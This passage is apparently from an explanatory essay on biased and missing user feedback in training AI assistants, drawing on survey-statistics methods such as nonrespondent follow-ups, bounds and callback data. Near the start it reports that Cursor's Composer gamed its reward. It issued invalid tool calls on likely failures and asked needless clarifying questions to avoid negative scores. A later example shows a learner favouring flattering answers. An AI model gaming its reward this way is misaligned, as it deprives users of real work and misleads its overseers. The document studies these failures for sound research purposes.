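In this case, developers want the model to avoid judgement by showing nothing when users would probably reject its suggestion, because unwanted suggestions distract programmers. They deliberately score showing nothing as zero, rather than using zero as a guess at a missing judgement. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, that means about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

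But the feedback is one-sided, as it is for the bank. If the model stays silent in a situation where users would have accepted 40% of its suggestions, no user can correct it. Policy gradient methods vary the model's behaviour at random, so it should still make some suggestions in such situations. The post doesn't report how often the model was wrongly silent.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. It also describes two ways Composer had learned to avoid bad scores.

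Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing correctly formed instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative. Cursor didn't need to predict the missing score, because an invalid call is a failure whatever the user thinks of the rest of the work.

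In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. No data was discarded, but part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be punished for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix, because a question is the right response to an unclear request. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of edits would have fallen sharply without intervention. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the model's behaviour, but the post doesn't give the new formula.

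These accounts come from Cursor itself, which doesn't report how many tasks were affected or how much each fix helped. It does report A/B tests of the training as a whole for Composer 1.5, in which the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The message figure can't show whether users who wrote nothing were satisfied, but the edit figure doesn't depend on users writing in.

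Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on longer tasks. Users now typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but they may return to a long task only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect those responses to be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

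## How can feedback be collected so that the bias can be measured?

Cursor could recognize an invalid tool call as a failure without asking anyone. When only users know whether an answer was good, the operator has to get judgements from people who didn't volunteer them.

### Following up some of the silent users

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz worked out a way to measure this bias. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel describe their design in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* (2018). Researchers mail a cheap questionnaire to everyone in the sample, then send interviewers to a random selection of the people who didn't return it. Because the selection is random, these people represent everyone who didn't reply, even if nonrespondents think very differently from those who did.

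Out of 1,000 users of the assistant's style A, 160 reply and 43.75% of them are satisfied. Suppose the operator picks 100 of the 840 silent users at random and gets a judgement from every one of them. About 75 will be satisfied, and the two groups together give

0.16 × 43.75% + 0.84 × 75% = 7% + 63% = 70%.

This is the true figure, and the operator didn't need to know why anyone was silent.

The estimate still has a chance error. In the notation of *Subsampling rules for item non response of an estimator*, slightly simplified, its variance is

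σ²/n + W × (K − 1) × σ_s²/n,

where n is the number of conversations, W is the share of silent users and the operator follows up one silent user in K. The variance of judgements is σ² among all users and σ_s² among silent ones. The first term is the error that would remain if everyone replied, and the second is the price of following up only some people. For style A, K is 8.4 and the variance is 0.21/1,000 + 0.84 × 7.4 × 0.1875/1,000, or about 0.0014. The standard error is therefore 3.7 percentage points.

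Volunteered ratings can't match this, however many there are. After 100,000 conversations in style A, their average is still 26 points too low, while adding 100 follow-ups gives an estimate that is typically off by less than 4 points. Even two follow-ups would reduce the typical error slightly, from 26.3 points to 25.7.

Large surveys have made errors of this size. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that a survey on Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week put first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among American adults 17 percentage points too high. The survey's operators object in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can show how well a survey suits every purpose, such as tracking trends. An assistant's operator might use volunteered ratings to track trends between follow-ups. This works only while the bias stays the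 same, and a learner that keeps changing its behaviour may change the bias.

Follow-ups can also make an estimate worse. Style B's replies are a fair sample, so after 100,000 conversations their average has a standard error of 0.5 points. Replacing it with an estimate that relies on 100 follow-ups raises the standard error to 4.4 points and removes no bias. Thompson and colleagues warn that the added variance can cancel out the whole reduction in bias. But the operator can't tell beforehand which style has the fair sample. The operator would need follow-up judgements from about 260 silent users of each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap between the two styles.

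An online learner could follow up with one in 50 of the users who give no feedback, for as long as it runs. To reach the same precision as with complete feedback, it would need about 38 times as many conversations in style A. This is slow, but the average would approach the correct value, so the learner's losses could eventually stop.

Some silent users reply after the operator has selected the follow-up sample. If such a user wasn't selected, an unbiased estimate has to leave the reply out, because the sample already represents that user. Thompson and colleagues write that many survey managers find discarding these replies extremely distasteful. They count the replies anyway, which adds some bias, and select the sample late so that there are few of them. An assistant's operator could also wait until most replies are in before selecting the sample.

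### When people refuse again

Many people don't answer the follow-up, although Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone would. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes two American surveys in which about 40% of the people selected for follow-up responded. The General Social Survey itself still had 2,171 unresolved cases after about ten weeks. Its staff dropped half of them at random, pursued the other half for about ten more weeks and counted each of those interviews twice. People interviewed in the second phase were more likely to have full-time jobs and high incomes, so the extra work reached a different group. The final response rate was 70%.

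Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, apply the worst-case bounds described earlier to the people who refuse twice. Suppose that 60% of the selected users of style A answer, and 80% of those are satisfied. The bounds for style A are then:

lower bound = 0.07 + 0.84 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 47%

upper bound = 47% + 0.84 × 0.4 = 81%

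The follow-up narrows the bounds, which were 7% and 91% without it, but they are still too wide to show that style A beats style B. About 94% of the follow-ups in style A would have to get a response to meet the 5% limit on silent users given earlier, which guarantees that the bounds separate two styles 10 points apart.

Coppock and colleagues tried the method in an experiment on how news articles affect people's views of political polarization. Of 1,980 participants, 536 didn't complete a second survey ten days later. The effect of the article on a scale from 0 to 6 could therefore lie between −1.54 and 1.71. The researchers offered 100 of the missing participants $4 instead of the original $1, and 72 answered. Their answers narrowed the range to between −0.34 and 0.57, which still doesn't show whether the article had any effect.

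An operator who finds the worst case too pessimistic can apply it to only some of the people who refused twice and assume that the rest resemble those who answered the follow-up. If everyone who refused twice resembles those who answered, the estimate for style A is 74%. If style B's true figure is 60%, style A stays ahead as long as the worst case applies to no more than about half of the people who refused twice.

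The method also assumes that a person would give the same judgement in both rounds. Coppock and colleagues point out that a different way of asking, a payment or a long gap can each break this assumption. But asking in the same way again may reach only the same kind of people. *Double sampling for informatively missing data in electronic health record-based comparative effectiveness* (2022) considers follow-up most justifiable when the second method differs from the first, such as a telephone call to patients whose records are incomplete. The operator therefore needs a method that reaches new people without changing what they say. Sometimes researchers can find the missing outcome in a patient's file without asking anyone, as *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023) notes. This works for medical facts, but a transcript may not show what a user thought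 of an answer.

### Varying the request at random

An operator can also test for bias by asking in different ways. Suppose half of style A's users, chosen at random, see the usual small rating buttons. The other half see a request that covers the screen until they rate the answer or dismiss it. Out of 1,000 users in each group, these reply:

| | Small buttons | Large request |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who reply | 70 | 280 |
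| Dissatisfied users who reply | 90 | 150 |
| Visible satisfaction | 43.75% | 65% |

The two groups differ only in the request, so their averages should be about equal if replying is unrelated to satisfaction. The difference of 21 points is far too large to be due to chance. Equal averages would not have ruled out bias, because people who would ignore either request might differ from everyone else.

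Of the 270 additional replies in the experiment, 210 (78%) are positive. This is the satisfaction rate among people who answer the large request but would ignore the small buttons, provided that the large request doesn't discourage anyone from replying or irritate people into giving lower ratings. The experiment doesn't measure satisfaction among the 570 people who ignore both. If they were as satisfied as the extra repliers, overall satisfaction would be 72%, close to the true 70%, but the experiment doesn't guarantee that they are.

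In Norway, a similar assumption would have failed badly. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, studied a government survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown of 2020. The survey gave randomly chosen groups different chances, from 0% to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The researchers could check the results against official records of earnings, which covered people who didn't take part:

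| | No chance of a card | 7% or 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Share who took part | 46% | 52% |
| Participants' earnings compared with the population's average | 18% higher | 30% higher |

Both participation and the bias increased. Based on the figures, the people persuaded by the higher chance earned roughly 2.2 times the average, although this estimate is imprecise because there were so few of them. The people who still didn't take part earned less than average, so assuming that they were like those who had been persuaded would have led to overestimating average earnings by about 75%.

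Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions. Payment can persuade only people who have seen the invitation, so varying the payment alone gives no information about those who missed it. Reminders can reach them too. A model that used both the payments and the timing of the reminders came closer to the official figures than existing methods did.

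Payment may also change the answers. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) warns that people paid per survey have a reason to rush or to let an AI program answer for them. The Norwegian survey showed no sign of this. About 98% of answers on whether people had applied for unemployment benefits matched official records, and this share hardly varied with the payment. Airbnb's coupons, however, seem to have produced some reviews that were not frank.

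An operator can also vary when it asks for feedback. If OpenAI had asked some users about an answer immediately and others a month later, it could have picked up regrets that a thumbs-up button never records. But the two groups' responses could differ either because people had changed their minds or because different people had replied. The operator would have to ask some users at both times to separate these explanations.

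### Recording why a judgement is missing

The Norwegian result is a good reason not to record every missing judgement as the same blank. A feedback system can distinguish several cases:

| What happened | What the operator can conclude |
|---|---|
| The system sent no request | The system's own rule explains the silence, so the operator can calculate how likely a request was |
| The request or the reply got lost | There is a technical fault, which may affect bad sessions most |
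| The request arrived, but the user didn't see it | The user may have left early, or the request may be easy to miss |
| The user saw the request and declined | The choice may depend on the judgement |
| The user answered "cannot tell" | The user considered the answer but couldn't judge it, which is different from declining |
| The user has not answered yet | It is too early to count the user as silent |

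The third case is the hardest to establish because a program can record that a request appeared on the screen but not that anyone noticed it. Each record should also include the version of the assistant, the time, and the probability that the system would send the request. That probability is needed to weight the replies correctly later.

Recording whether users saw the feedback request, as well as whether they replied, helps to explain changes in the reply rate. Suppose 40% of users see the request and 40% of those reply, which gives a reply rate of 16%. If the rate falls to 12% because only 30% of users now see the request, the cause may be a display fault or users leaving sooner. If it falls to 12% because 40% still see the request but only 30% of those reply, users have become less willing to answer.

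Researchers can use records of repeated requests to estimate the responses of people who never reply. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, analysed a postal survey about the 2020 presidential election in the United States. Of the people who answered the first request, 87.9% said they had voted, compared with 81.9% of those who answered only after a second request. The official turnout of 66.4% implies a rate of 42.4% among those who never answered. Assuming that these people voted at the same rate as the late repliers would have left a large error.

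Li and colleagues assume instead that the link between voting and replying was equally strong for both requests. Suppose the assistant asks its silent users of style A a second time, and again 10% of the satisfied and 30% of the dissatisfied ones reply. Out of the original 1,000 users, that adds 63 positive and 63 negative replies. If μ is the true share of satisfied users, the assumption gives

[0.09 / (0.91 − μ)] / [0.07 / (μ − 0.07)] = [0.063 / (0.847 − μ)] / [0.063 / (μ − 0.133)].

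The left side of the equation is the odds that a dissatisfied user replies to the first request, divided by the odds that a satisfied user does. The right side is the same ratio for the second request. The only possible solution is μ = 0.7. Assuming that the remaining users resemble those who replied to the second request would have given 49%.

In the election survey, this approach produced estimates very close to the official turnout. It can fail if the first request changes the mix of people who remain. If the angriest users had already complained, for example, only 10% of the assistant's remaining dissatisfied users might answer the second request, and the same equation would give 88%. A third request offers a partial check, because the operator can compare the replies with a prediction based on the first two.

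### Holding back updates

When reply rates shift suddenly, a learner should stop updating until the operator knows why. The operator has to compare rates separately for each version of the assistant, because a change of style alone can alter the overall rate. Within style A, 1,000 conversations should produce about 160 replies, give or take 12, so 120 would be a clear sign that the rate had changed. An operator who checks continuously needs a sequential test like the one for lost records.

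During the pause, the assistant can keep using both styles in their existing proportions and storing the feedback. If it used only one style, the operator would learn nothing new about the other. When the assistant learns from a reward model, the operator should pause that training as well as hold back the new feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a reward model lets training continue while human feedback arrives more slowly. Holding back only the feedback would therefore let the assistant keep changing, and the reward model would have to score behaviour that no rater has judged.

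Waiting for feedback delays the benefit of a good update. Suppose the assistant has 100,000 conversations a day and the next update would move all of them from one style to another. If the new style satisfies 10 percentage points more users, each day of waiting means 10,000 fewer satisfied users. If it satisfies 10 points fewer, the update causes the same daily loss until someone notices. If a follow-up survey would settle the question in three days and a bad update would go unnoticed for 30, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that the update is bad exceeds 3/33, or about 9%. If users are reporting serious harm, the operator should return to an earlier version without waiting for the survey.

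The operator's next step depends on the cause. If a fault destroyed replies, the operator can repair the channel and discard all feedback from the affected period, for every style. Discarding only the suspicious ratings would create a new bias. If users have changed their habits, the old response propensities no longer apply, and the operator needs new follow-ups for each style.

### Early signs of a late judgement

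Sometimes a judgement is late for good reason, as when a user needs a month to find out whether advice worked. The operator can then ask a random share of users directly to get their judgements sooner, or look for early observations that predict the eventual judgements.

In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) studies both for programs that learn to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose n cases are waiting, a share q of the outcomes arrive in time, and the operator immediately obtains B more from randomly chosen cases. The program then learns roughly as well as it would from nq + B complete cases. With 10,000 cases, half of them on time, 500 extra outcomes raise this number from 5,000 to 5,500. The result assumes that the program already has the probability of each outcome among the pending cases. The 500 random cases give a fair average even without those probabilities.

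In Gaikwad's simulations, a program did even better when it requested outcomes that were likely to be late and on which its candidate models disagreed. But these cases are not a representative sample, so a learner can't simply average them. With a fixed budget of 160 cases, the program also learned better from the fastest rater, who returned 138 judgements in time, than from ten raters of mixed speed, who returned 84. But Gaikwad's raters differed only in speed. If fast raters also judge differently from slow ones, choosing raters for their speed biases the feedback.

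In a simulation where one kind of outcome usually arrived sooner than the other, programs that discarded late cases or counted them as negative stopped improving, even with 6,400 examples. Programs given the true pattern of delays kept improving. Learning that pattern from incomplete data remains an open problem.

Waiting a while can be better than using the first available judgement. Gaikwad simulated outcomes that were often wrong at first but became more reliable with time. Data collection had a fixed deadline, so longer waits left fewer usable cases. The program's excess error was 6.8 percentage points when it used outcomes immediately and almost zero when it waited a moderate time, but rose again with longer waits.

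How much an early observation can save depends partly on how simple it is. Gaikwad cites a result by Esposito and colleagues for a bandit learner that sees an intermediate observation before each late reward. With K arms, a delay of d decisions and S possible values of the observation, regret grows as

√((K + min(S, d)) × T).

With two arms, a delay of 1,000 and an observation with three possible values, the number in the inner brackets is 5. With 1,000 or more possible values, it is 1,002, and the regret rate is about 14 times as high. An observation with that many values doesn't help, because the learner would have to find out separately what each value predicts.

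Early observations can mislead a learner if their relationship to the later outcome differs between arms. Suppose the assistant's operator wants to know whether users are satisfied after a month, and uses their return the next day as an early sign. With plain answers, half of the users return. A month later, 80% of those who returned and 40% of those who didn't are satisfied, so the average is 60%. With flattering answers, 75% return. A learner that applied the same percentages would estimate that 70% of these users will be satisfied after a month. But if only 60% of those who return are satisfied, the true figure is 55%. The learner would choose the flattering answers, and more next-day data would only increase its confidence in that choice.

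The percentages can also be biased if the operator calculates them only from users who volunteer a judgement after a month, because this leaves out the users who stay silent.

Following up a random sample of silent users corrects both errors. The operator uses the early sign to predict every silent user's judgement, then adjusts the predictions by the average error found in the sample. This is the doubly robust estimator from earlier, except that the operator sets the probability of a follow-up and so knows it exactly. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the sampled users answer. Better predictions only reduce the number of follow-ups needed. For style A, with the earlier return rates of 80% and 40%, knowing who came back the next day would cut that number by about a seventh.
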